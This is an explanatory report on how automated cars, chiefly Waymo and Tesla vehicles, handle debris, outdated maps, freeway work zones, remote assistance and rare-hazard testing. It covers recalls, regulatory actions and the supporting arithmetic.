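A single collision does not show how often the software hits debris. Edmunds' *Is Our Tesla Model Y's Full Self-Driving Tech Really Worth $8,000?* gives slightly broader evidence, from a car its staff had driven for more than 4,000 miles. The reviewer found that the software would not shift within its lane to avoid roadkill, tyre debris or potholes, and that it switched itself off if the driver turned the wheel a little too far to avoid them. Edmunds was describing ordinary driving, although Jalopnik's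 *Tesla Influencers Attempt Coast-To-Coast FSD Trip. They Don't Make It Very Far* cites this as a test result. Edmunds did not set out objects at known distances or count how many the car avoided, so its report does not establish whether the software failed to detect the hazards or detected them but did not steer around them.

The same reviewer described the opposite error with Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. At every junction on one stretch of straight highway, the car suddenly slowed by about 20 mph and displayed a warning about curves. A system that reacted more cautiously to debris could cause the same kind of phantom braking.

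NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a US investigation into whether Full Self-Driving detects when its view is poor and warns the driver. The investigation does not settle how well the software handles a ramp in clear weather. Tesla has also changed the software since the collision. S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* reports that a 2026 version refined the handling of rare edge cases, but does not report a measured improvement for debris.

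### Braking, swerving or driving over it

Even a car that detects debris in time may have no safe option. If it brakes hard, the vehicle behind may hit it. If it swerves, it may hit a vehicle in the next lane or leave the road. If it drives on, the object may burst a tyre, damage the underside or fly up into another car.

At high speed, changing lanes takes less distance than stopping. A car that steers one way and then back, with a constant sideways acceleration a, takes 2√(y/a) seconds to move y metres sideways. For a lane 3.65 metres wide and an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, that is 2.2 seconds. With half a second added for reaction, a car at 75 mph travels 91 metres while changing lanes and 110 metres while stopping. At 30 mph, it travels 36 metres while changing lanes and only 22 while stopping. A car that notices debris late on a highway may therefore have room to swerve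 but not to stop.

Nearly 37% of deaths in debris collisions happen because a driver swerved to avoid an object, according to an AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety study cited in Axios' *Self-driving trucks are learning to circumvent major road debris* (2022). That figure does not show that hitting the object is safer, because it doesn't count drivers who swerved successfully. An automated car also has an advantage over a startled driver because it can continuously track nearby vehicles and detect whether the next lane is free before it needs to move.

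Axios reported in 2022 that Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, had trained its software to identify debris and steer clear of it at highway speeds. Axios did not say how far away the software could detect a tyre or a sofa. A truck travelling at 65 mph that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 120 metres to stop. A published detection range for small, dark objects would show whether the truck could brake in time or would need a free lane to steer into.

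Sometimes a car has neither room to stop nor a free lane to move into. In the Electrek article, the writer describes hitting part of a truck tyre in 2020 while using Autopilot. He was following a truck that had just driven over it, and he had less than two seconds to react. He had a ditch to his right and a car to his left, so he braked and hit the tyre at a lower speed. The repair estimate was still about $10,000. Better detection would have helped little because the truck had hidden the tyre, but a longer following distance would have given him more time.

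Slowing down early is often the best first response. At 55 mph, the car in the first example needs 63 metres to stop instead of 110, so it can wait until the object fills five rows of pixels instead of three before deciding whether to brake hard. Brake lights or a line of cars changing lanes can provide an even earlier warning, but the software has to interpret them correctly. In November 2026, a driverless Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic so that officers could clear debris, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

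The right choice also depends on what the object is made of. Suppose hitting a steel bar does 100 units of harm, braking hard with a vehicle close behind does 10, moving into an empty lane does 1, and driving over an empty plastic bag does none. If braking or changing lanes reliably avoids the object, the car should brake hard only when the chance that the object is steel is above 10%, but change lanes when it is above 1%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a car should not respond to every unknown object the same way.

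Anomaly segmentation and occupancy do not give that probability, because a bag and a steel bar may fill the same pixels or the same cube. The *DriveOSS* benchmark gives foam blocks, rubbish bags, ladders and metal barriers a single label, so even a model with a perfect score might be unable to tell them apart. SAFe can group unfamiliar objects that look alike, but it does not estimate their weight or hardness.

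Movement and radar reflections can also help identify an object. An empty bag moves in the wind and changes shape from frame to frame. Steel usually reflects radar much more strongly than thin plastic, though a flat plate can reflect the signal away from the car. None of these clues is reliable alone, since a bag may contain bricks and a wooden plank is almost invisible to radar. If the car still can't identify the object and the next lane is occupied, it has to weigh the risk of hitting the object against the risk of being hit from behind if it brakes.

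## What happens when the road no longer matches the map?

When a road crew has just closed a freeway lane with cones and signs, a car's stored map may still show the lane as open. The closure changes the rules for that stretch of road, whereas a pothole, a flood or a ladder is a physical hazard. The closed lane may be smooth, dry and empty for several hundred metres, but the danger is further on, where people are working on foot.

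### What the car uses its map for

An automated car uses its high-definition map partly to find its own position. Satellite positioning can be several metres out between tall buildings, which is more than the width of a lane. The software therefore estimates where the car is by taking its last position and adding the movement its wheel and motion sensors have measured since. It calculates where the stored kerbs, poles and lane lines should appear from there, then adjusts the estimate until they line up with the lidar and camera data.

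This gives two estimates, a prediction x_p with a typical error σ_p and a map match x_m with a typical error σ_m. A standard way to combine them gives more weight to the more precise one:

x = (x_p/σ_p² + x_m/σ_m²) / (1/σ_p² + 1/σ_m²)

If the prediction is typically 30 centimetres out and the map match 10, the map match gets 90% of the weight.

Suppose a crew moves the lane lines and barriers one metre to the left. If the change is abrupt, the two estimates suddenly differ by a metre. That would happen by chance in fewer than 1 in 600 matches, so the software has good reason to suspect the map. But if the lines shift gradually over 100 metres of road, a car that checks its position every 2.5 metres finds only about 2.5 centimetres of new disagreement each time. Its estimated position can then slide sideways with the lines without any single check looking wrong. Landmarks the crew did not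 move, such as bridges and buildings, help prevent this.

The map also supplies information that the sensors cannot yet provide, such as the shape of the road beyond a bend, or that is slow to work out on the spot, such as which traffic light applies to which lane. The software also uses the map to predict what the sensors will detect. If the map shows a traffic light above a junction, the software can look for it there and treat a red glow elsewhere as a probable tail light. This reduces false alarms, but it makes a temporary light at roadworks easier to dismiss.

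A map can mislead a car even where the road has not changed. In May 2024, an empty Waymo in Phoenix drove down an alley lined with wooden utility poles at road level, with no kerb in front of them. According to The Robot Report, the car hit one at 8 mph (13 km/h) as it pulled over, and its software had assigned the pole a low damage score.

Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 672 cars after one car's sensors and map both failed to keep it from hitting a pole. The company improved the software's response to poles and added a hard road edge to the map between the poles and the drivable surface, according to ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) shows that Waymo began work on both repairs the day after the crash.

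### From a mismatch to a new map

To detect a change, the software uses the map and the car's estimated position to predict what the sensors should record, then compares this with what they do record. Most differences do not mean the road has changed. A lorry may be hiding a stop sign, the detector may have missed the sign, or the position estimate may be slightly off.

Suppose a detector finds 95% of the stop signs in plain view, and 1 in 10,000 mapped signs has disappeared since the last survey. After one pass with a clear view and no detection, the chance that the sign is gone is only 0.2%. If the detector's misses are independent, the chance rises to 44% after three such passes and 94% after four. A fleet can wait for the fourth pass before deleting the sign from its map.

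A car approaching a closed lane cannot wait for more passes to confirm the closure. Suppose 1 lane in 1,000 is closed on a given night, and the car detects a row of cones of a kind found at 90% of closures but also beside 0.5% of open lanes. The chance that the lane is closed is then about 15%. If the car also detects a flashing arrow board, which appears at 60% of closures and 0.1% of open lanes, the chance rises to 99%. If a list of planned roadworks had already raised the starting chance for that lane to 50%, the cones alone would bring it above 99%.

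The car also needs a rule for when the map and the sensors disagree. For signs, it can follow whichever is stricter, and stop if either the map or the camera image contains a stop sign. This rule fails where a road crew routes traffic over a solid line into what is normally the oncoming lane. The map marks that lane as forbidden and cones block the other one, so a car that obeyed both would stop in the road.

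The car uploads what it found to warn the rest of the fleet. A server compares this with reports from other cars, and a person or a program confirms the change before sending every car a temporary update. Without confirmation, one false report could close an open road to the whole fleet. If cars wrongly reported a closure on 1 pass in 1,000, a fleet making 100,000 passes a day would produce 100 false closures daily. Requiring a matching report from a second car would reduce that to one every ten days if the errors were independent, but the second car would have to reach a real closure without a warning. The fleet also has to detect when the crew has left, or it will keep avoiding an open lane.

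Several cars can reach a closure before anyone intervenes. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reports that six Waymos got stuck on a closed road at a freeway on-ramp one night that April. The first had pulled over into a coned-off area, and other Waymos and some human drivers followed it. Waymo said that the first car's only other route was the freeway, which the company then used only with a human driver. Waymo directed other cars elsewhere, and its roadside staff helped clear the lanes within 30 minutes.

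Public authorities can also supply changes directly. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces state rules, adopted in April 2026, that let officials send manufacturers zones their cars must not enter.

### Why a car can detect every cone and miss the closure

A traffic cone is much easier to detect than most debris. Detectors can learn to recognise cones in advance, and one 70 centimetres high would fill about 14 rows of pixels at 110 metres on the example camera from earlier sections. But a single cone means very little on its own, so the car has to interpret how the cones are arranged.

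Crews usually close a lane with a taper, a slanting line of cones that gradually crosses it. Suppose the taper crosses a lane 3.65 metres wide over a distance of 240 metres, with a cone every 20 metres. The first four cones span 60 metres of road but cut off only 0.9 metres of the lane. Software that used only those four could place them along the lane's edge. It has to fit a line through more cones and extend that line to detect that the lane ends.

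Beyond the taper, the cones run parallel to the lanes, so the row looks much the same whether the closed lane is on its left or its right. A car that joins the freeway from a ramp may never pass the taper, so it has to rely on other clues.

| What the car detects | What it could mean | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A row of cones between two lanes | The left lane is closed, or the right one is | The taper, an arrow board, workers or machines |
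| A "ramp closed" sign | The ramp is closed now, or only at certain hours | Cones across the entrance, the time, a list of planned works |
| A few cones on the shoulder | A crew is about to start, or has left them behind | Whether the line continues into the lane |
| Tape near an opening | The way is closed, or the tape has come loose | Whether it still spans the opening |

A planner that treats traffic cones only as objects to avoid can steer the car between them into a closed lane if the gaps are wide enough. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a car changing lanes with a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared needs a gap of about 26 metres, so cones 40 metres apart leave more than enough room.

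The software also has to keep following a temporary rule when the evidence for it goes out of view. In May 2026, a Waymo correctly stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand at a junction. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the way ahead cleared, the car moved off without permission and collided with another vehicle, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo found that its software had not kept applying the instruction to stop while the officer was hidden. The same applies to a lane closure, because the lane stays closed even when a lorry hides the next cone.

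### Chains and gates

A chain across a driveway also changes where a car can go, and it is much harder to detect than a cone. At 30 metres, a chain 3 centimetres thick fills about two rows of pixels. Lidar layers 0.2 degrees apart are about 10 centimetres apart at that range, so a level chain will fall between them in roughly 70% of sweeps. A sagging chain crosses more layers but may return only a few points from each. A gate is larger, but it may be open by day and shut at night, so a map that shows a clear road will be wrong when the gate is shut.

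NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo vehicles whose software could lead them to hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had identified seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told it of nine more between February and December 2024. Nobody was hurt. Waymo attributed the collisions to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded to them, but did not say how many had each cause.

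Waymo had installed new software on all the cars by 26 December 2024, more than four months before it decided on the recall. It wrote that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions but gave no rate. The last collision in the filing happened on 11 December, while the company was still installing the update, and the filing does not include that car's software version.

### Thirteen cars in freeway work zones

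Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Five months after the launch, Waymo's cars began driving into freeway roadworks.

The report NHTSA published on the June 2026 recall describes two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

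Waymo left the cause field blank but described the defect as wrongly prioritising "the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a planning error and the second is a perception error, and Waymo did not report how many cars made each.

A car can take the same path whether its software misreads a lane closure or recognises it but gives it too little weight. Suppose a planner assigns each possible path a penalty and chooses the path with the lowest. Staying among merging traffic has a penalty of 5, for the risk of a collision, and entering the lane beyond the cones has a penalty of 20 times the probability that the lane is closed. If the software misreads the cones and estimates that probability at 15%, the penalty for entering is only 3, so the car enters. If the software is 99% sure that the lane is closed, but the planner multiplies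 this by 4 instead of 20, the penalty is about 4 and the car still enters. The numbers are invented, but the second case matches what Waymo described as putting other hazards first.

A passenger's account in the CBS News report *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* suggests what those other hazards may have been. Elliot Slade was travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when his Waymo approached merging lanes where, he said, cars were "all over the place". He said the car sped up despite construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance. Police chased it before it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. The car may have sped up to get clear of the merging traffic, but Slade could not have known what its software had detected.

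The recall covered 3,871 cars, all capable of driving on freeways without a human driver. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and prioritise them over other freeway hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one, so the car did not have to be certain before responding. Waymo separately changed its operations to identify planned closures and allow more remote assistance to cars that entered one. Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, and public rides returned from 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

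### California's freeway ban

The incidents resumed in the autumn. On 5 November, three driverless Waymos drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The attempt to pass police vehicles during a traffic break, mentioned earlier, happened the next day on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) attributes these dates to Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places both incidents in the following week.

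On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into zones where workers and equipment were present. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day, but continued testing on freeways outside California with trained staff behind the wheel.

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 cars with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. Tiền Phong adds that Waymo had narrowed its operating limits on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, so the three incidents on 9 November happened despite that restriction. Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and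 11 November.

| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | What the cars did | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | June |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones in the Bay Area | June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes | November |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered coned-off construction areas | November |

The June software did not solve the problem, though it may have made it less common. The filings list 13 incidents over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn. Outside researchers can't properly compare the rates because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars encountered in each period. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

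The incidents also came in clusters, with five cars on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on each of two days in November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas human drivers vary more. Sharing map changes between cars does little to prevent such clusters if the first car does not recognise the closure, because it then reports no change. A person watching the fleet could notice a car driving through a work zone and close that road to the others.

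As of late November, Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy and was keeping driverless cars off freeways in the meantime. The California DMV will review its freeway ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

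### Would a car with less of a map do better?

Some developers, including Tesla, do not rely on high-definition maps. Their cars use a simpler navigation map to choose a route, and detect lanes, kerbs and junctions from sensor data as they drive. A neural network can map these features locally and update the map several times a second, or an end-to-end system can plan a path directly from images.

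This design saves the developer from surveying every street before opening a service and from keeping the survey up to date. The car also has no detailed record of last month's lane layout that could conflict with today's. But it has to work out everything from what is visible now, even when snow or floodwater covers the lane lines. It also can't check what it sees against a detailed map. If a lorry hides a stop sign, a car with such a map can still stop, while a car without one may have no indication that the sign is there.

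Developers can combine the two approaches by treating the stored map as evidence that may be wrong. During training, they can hide or alter parts of the map so that the system learns to rely on its sensors when they conflict with the map. Choosing how often to do this is difficult, because a system trained on too many false maps may learn to ignore accurate ones.

A camera-only car with no stored map would still have to choose between following the painted lines and following the cones at a closed lane, because the paint usually stays on the road after the crew sets out its cones. It would also have been trained on recordings in which the space between two painted lines was nearly always open to traffic.

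The June recall report attributes the 13 incidents to poor recognition of the work zones and to the wrong priorities, and none to an out-of-date map. A car without a detailed map could fail in both ways. A more current map might have helped in Phoenix, because crews had planned those closures in advance and Waymo could have marked the ramps as closed on its map before any car had to read the signs.

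## What does the car do when it cannot handle the road ahead?

When a robotaxi meets a flood, an unknown object or a confusing row of cones, its software first has to detect that its confidence is low, and the car then slows down. If confidence stays low, the car can plan another route, or ask a remote assistant and wait for an answer. If neither works, it should stop in a minimal risk condition, preferably parked out of the way of traffic. If it cannot move again by itself, someone has to fetch it.

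### How software can detect its own uncertainty

A perception network attaches a probability to each answer. Engineers check whether these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given a 90% probability are right 90% of the time. But calibration is an average, and rare hazards barely affect it. Suppose a network classifies 10,000 stretches of road, 10 of them flooded, and gives each a 99.9% probability of being dry. It is right about 9,990 of them, or 99.9%, so it is perfectly calibrated even though it misses every flood.

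Another method is to train several networks separately, each from a different random starting point, and compare their answers. In familiar scenes they should agree, because they learned from many similar examples. In unfamiliar ones they have to extrapolate, and may do so differently. A common measure of the result is

disagreement = H(average p) − average of H(p)

where p is each network's probability that the road is passable. H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, which is 0 when a network is certain and 1 when it is at 50%. If two networks both give 50%, the disagreement is 0, which suggests a scene that is ambiguous but familiar, such as a few cones on the shoulder. If one gives 1% and the other 99%, the average is still 50% but the disagreement is 0.92, which suggests a scene unlike the training data.

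Networks trained on the same recordings can also make the same mistake. If nearly every smooth grey surface in those recordings was dry asphalt, all the networks may label still floodwater as road, with high confidence and almost no disagreement. Nothing then prompts the car to slow down or request help.

Checks that compare sensors directly are less prone to this error. A gap in the lidar data where the cameras show solid road is a reason for caution, even when the networks' confidence scores are high. But rain causes many such gaps, and a car that stopped for every one would rarely finish a trip in wet weather.

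### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is safe only in a suitable place. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 114 metres to stop. If a robotaxi has stopped in a fast lane just past a bend or the crest of a hill, approaching drivers may not see it until they are closer than that.

Stopping to wait for help can make things worse in a flood. If a car stops in 10 centimetres of water that is rising by a centimetre a minute, and a recovery crew takes 20 minutes to arrive, the water will be 30 centimetres deep by then, deep enough to put an electric car's battery at risk. Backing out early would be better if the road behind is clear.

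A stopped car can also endanger other people, even when the car itself is safe. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, stopped Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to the county's transport authority, SFCTA (2026). KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that on 1 March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin.

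SAE International's definition of "minimal risk condition" does not rule out stopping in a lane of moving traffic. Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition. He argues that a system that pauses in a moving lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4.

A planner can reduce the problem by always keeping a path to a safe stopping place available. A bridge or narrow work zone may have no such place, so the car has to determine whether it can get through before it enters.

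### What remote staff can do

Waymo's remote assistants respond to requests from the car's software, which can use or reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They may answer a question about the scene or suggest a path, but they do not watch the cars continuously. After a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Michigan phoned the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents.

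Some remote staff can move a car themselves. In Atlanta, an agent reversed one out of floodwater. At Waymo, only the Event Response Team, based in the United States, can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the office's investigation of seven companies.

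Waymo gives a median one-way signal delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 10 mph moves about 2.2 metres between filming something and receiving a response, even if the person reacts instantly. At 65 mph it moves 14.5 metres, which makes remote driving at that speed a poor idea. The delay hardly matters for a question about the scene in front of a parked car. When the connection fails or becomes too slow, several companies' cars are designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over.

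Waiting for a free agent can take far longer. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office.

A remote agent's prompt answer can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that stopped in Austin on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while children were boarding.

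The software had correctly detected that it was uncertain, and the agent who advised it made the mistake. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence was to blame. Neither seems likely, since the agent worked in the United States and the stop arms stayed out the whole time. All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice, but software that requests help because it cannot identify a hazard has little basis for rejecting bad advice.

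### One power cut, 1,593 stops

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that the car may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new.

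In a January filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had little trouble. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and cars stood at junctions waiting for answers. Waymo suspended rides about 55 minutes later. By then the evening's gridlock had made the cars harder to remove.

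The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that day, an average of almost two per car. (KQED and SFCTA report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars.) After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or tow trucks had to retrieve most of the others, and emergency workers moved two cars. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion. Even so, the stops lasted at least 53 hours in total. At a city hearing in March, the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

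Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. The city's emergency department called it 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, California law has required robotaxi companies to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

Staffing that is ample on a normal day can fall short in a power cut because many cars need help at once for the same reason. If each of the 829 cars needed help 1% of the time, at unrelated moments, about eight would need it at once on average, and 20 agents would almost always be enough. If a power cut raised the share to 5%, about 41 cars would need help at once, and about half of them would have to wait. A waiting car blocks others, some of which then need help as well. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in the images from that night, and argues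 that clearing such a jam may require staff to free particular cars first, instead of treating each request separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole district as having no power, so that cars there request fewer confirmations. These changes should prevent the same backlog, but if agents had been catching real mistakes, some cars will now make them. The changes would not help in a flood or an earthquake, when cars would send different requests. A storm that floods streets may also knock out the mobile network, and then no agent could answer.

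In a similar failure in spring 2026, at least a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in one Chinese city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026), which gives no cause. So many cars are unlikely to have met separate hazards at the same time, so a fault in something they share, such as software, a server or a network, is more plausible.

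### Warning the next car

Keeping cars away from a hazard reduces the number that need help. Zhou and colleagues designed their shared map, Safety4DM, to warn cars about a hazard before they reach it, and tested it in simulation.

In one system, a vision-language model examines an image from a car or a roadside unit, identifies the road condition and grades its severity from 0 to 3. A cloud server stores the result with the road, the affected lane and an expiry time. Another car, or its passenger, can then query the system about a road that is still out of sight. A language model interprets the question, an ordinary program looks up the records and does any calculation, and the language model turns the result into advice.

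The calculation can account for the road surface's effect on braking by using the lowest grip recorded for that road. At 50 km/h, a car's braking distance is about 14 metres with a friction coefficient of 0.7 and about 25 metres with a coefficient of 0.4.

The best version of the image model identified both the condition and its severity correctly in 89.8% of the test images. The full system answered 96.3% of about 7,300 questions correctly with one language model, and more than 93% with each of four others of similar or larger size. Without the lookup program, the first language model's score fell to 33.7%, so it could not do the calculations reliably by itself.

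An answer counted as correct if it matched the stored map, even where the map was wrong. The image model often misjudged flood depth, and every car that requested data on a misjudged road would have received the same wrong grade. The simulation also used photographs from a library instead of live camera views, so the results don't include the errors that a moving car or a weak radio link would add.

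The expiry time is also a compromise. A record that lasts an hour may still describe a puddle as shallow after the water has become deep, but one that lasts a minute may expire before the next car arrives.

At the March hearing, San Francisco's emergency and fire departments asked Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" notices. Waymo's representative said he could not commit to that at the meeting.

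### Does a recall prove that the problem is fixed?

When all of a company's cars share a software fault, the company has to change the software, and in the United States it may have to do so through a recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, with the number of vehicles affected and a description of the remedy. NHTSA checks that the report is complete, but it does not test or approve the remedy in advance.

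When ordinary cars are recalled, their owners take them in for a free repair. Waymo can update its whole fleet itself, so a recall may take no cars off the road and may come after the repair. A recall can also begin before there is a permanent repair, as with the recalls over floodwater and freeway work zones. If the danger seems to persist, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the remedy was adequate.

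Waymo's school bus recall shows that a completed remedy can leave questions open. In US states, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until it turns them off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the defect to software that Waymo installed widely in September 2025, which changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on to clear the road.

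| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known incident caused by the defect |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Waymo installs corrected software |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 systems |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes a bus in Austin after an agent's wrong answer |
| 25 March 2026 | Another Waymo passes a bus in Austin |
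| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the new software made its cars better than human drivers at this task. But the violations continued. The Austin school district had counted 23 by late January, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes the one in March.

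Most of the incidents that led to the November query happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The remedy may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the query came 51 weeks after installation ended, while the first known incident was only 8 weeks before that point. If the rate had stayed constant, about 86% of incidents would have fallen in the later period. If the true share were 60%, the rate would have dropped by roughly three-quarters, leaving aside school holidays and changes in fleet size.

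The remedy did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses, but the later incidents may not all have the same cause. The corrected software was meant to stop the cars from giving priority to clearing the road, and it could not prevent an agent from misidentifying a bus. A recall can therefore fix the defect it describes while the same dangerous behaviour continues for another reason. NHTSA is now trying to establish the causes.

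Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record and report the violation. The number of illegal passes per thousand encounters, before and after the update, would be better evidence. Waymo could probably calculate it, because its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. They meet impassable floods far less often, so a flood remedy that did not work could go unnoticed until the next severe storm.

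## Can enough rare hazards be collected from real driving?

Suppose a company wants to show that its cars mishandle fewer than 1 in 100 of the flooded underpasses they meet. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of n encounters in a row without a failure would be 0.99^n, which drops below 5% at 299 encounters. About 300 encounters without a failure are therefore enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. More generally, n encounters without a failure put the rate below about 3/n with the same confidence, a shortcut called the rule of three.

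If the cars meet such an underpass once per million miles, 300 encounters require 300 million miles. In 2026, Waymo reported more than 200 million driverless miles for its whole fleet, so even its entire history might not be enough. One failure raises the requirement to about 470 encounters, and two raise it to about 630.

The rule also assumes that the encounters are independent. If 300 cars with the same software drive up to the same flood in one evening, the results provide little more evidence than a single encounter would.

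Software updates weaken the evidence further. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a month would meet the hazard about 10 times, so if the company installs new software every month, each version gets about 10 encounters. Ten encounters without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 26%. Results from older versions are still useful if the update didn't change the relevant behaviour, but that is hard to establish. Waymo's school bus defect came from an update to how its cars predicted what other road users would do.

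The security specialist Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, points to a 2016 paper on how many miles of driving it would take to demonstrate reliability. The paper argued for measures other than side-by-side comparison with human drivers. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another. Most distances and speeds cause no trouble, so random testing can consist almost entirely of safe cases and record too few failures to estimate their rate.

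### How many kinds of surprise are left?

That arithmetic covers one known hazard. Philip Koopman (2018), an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, described a harder problem in slides for a NASA workshop. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles, and engineers fix each kind of surprise once they have seen it. The benefit of a billion miles of testing then depends on how many kinds there are:

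| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises at the start | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles between meetings with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds met in 1 billion test miles | Nearly all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Probably no surprises left | 1.01 million |

With 100,000 kinds, halving the rate of surprises would take about 69 billion test miles, even if every fix worked.

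Both fleets look the same at the start, but engineers can tell them apart by counting how many surprises are repeats. If nearly every surprise is the first of its kind, most kinds have yet to appear. A company could publish the share of surprises that are the first of their kind without revealing much about its software.

Koopman uses the term "heavy tail" for a long tail with very many kinds of surprise. In a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argued that a heavy tail could defeat any developer who relies on a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

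In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that many surprises are new combinations of familiar things. A car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed post and then go, but if a road worker is holding the sign on a pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it round. The training data probably include signs, poles and people, but may not include that combination. Even 100 familiar elements make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

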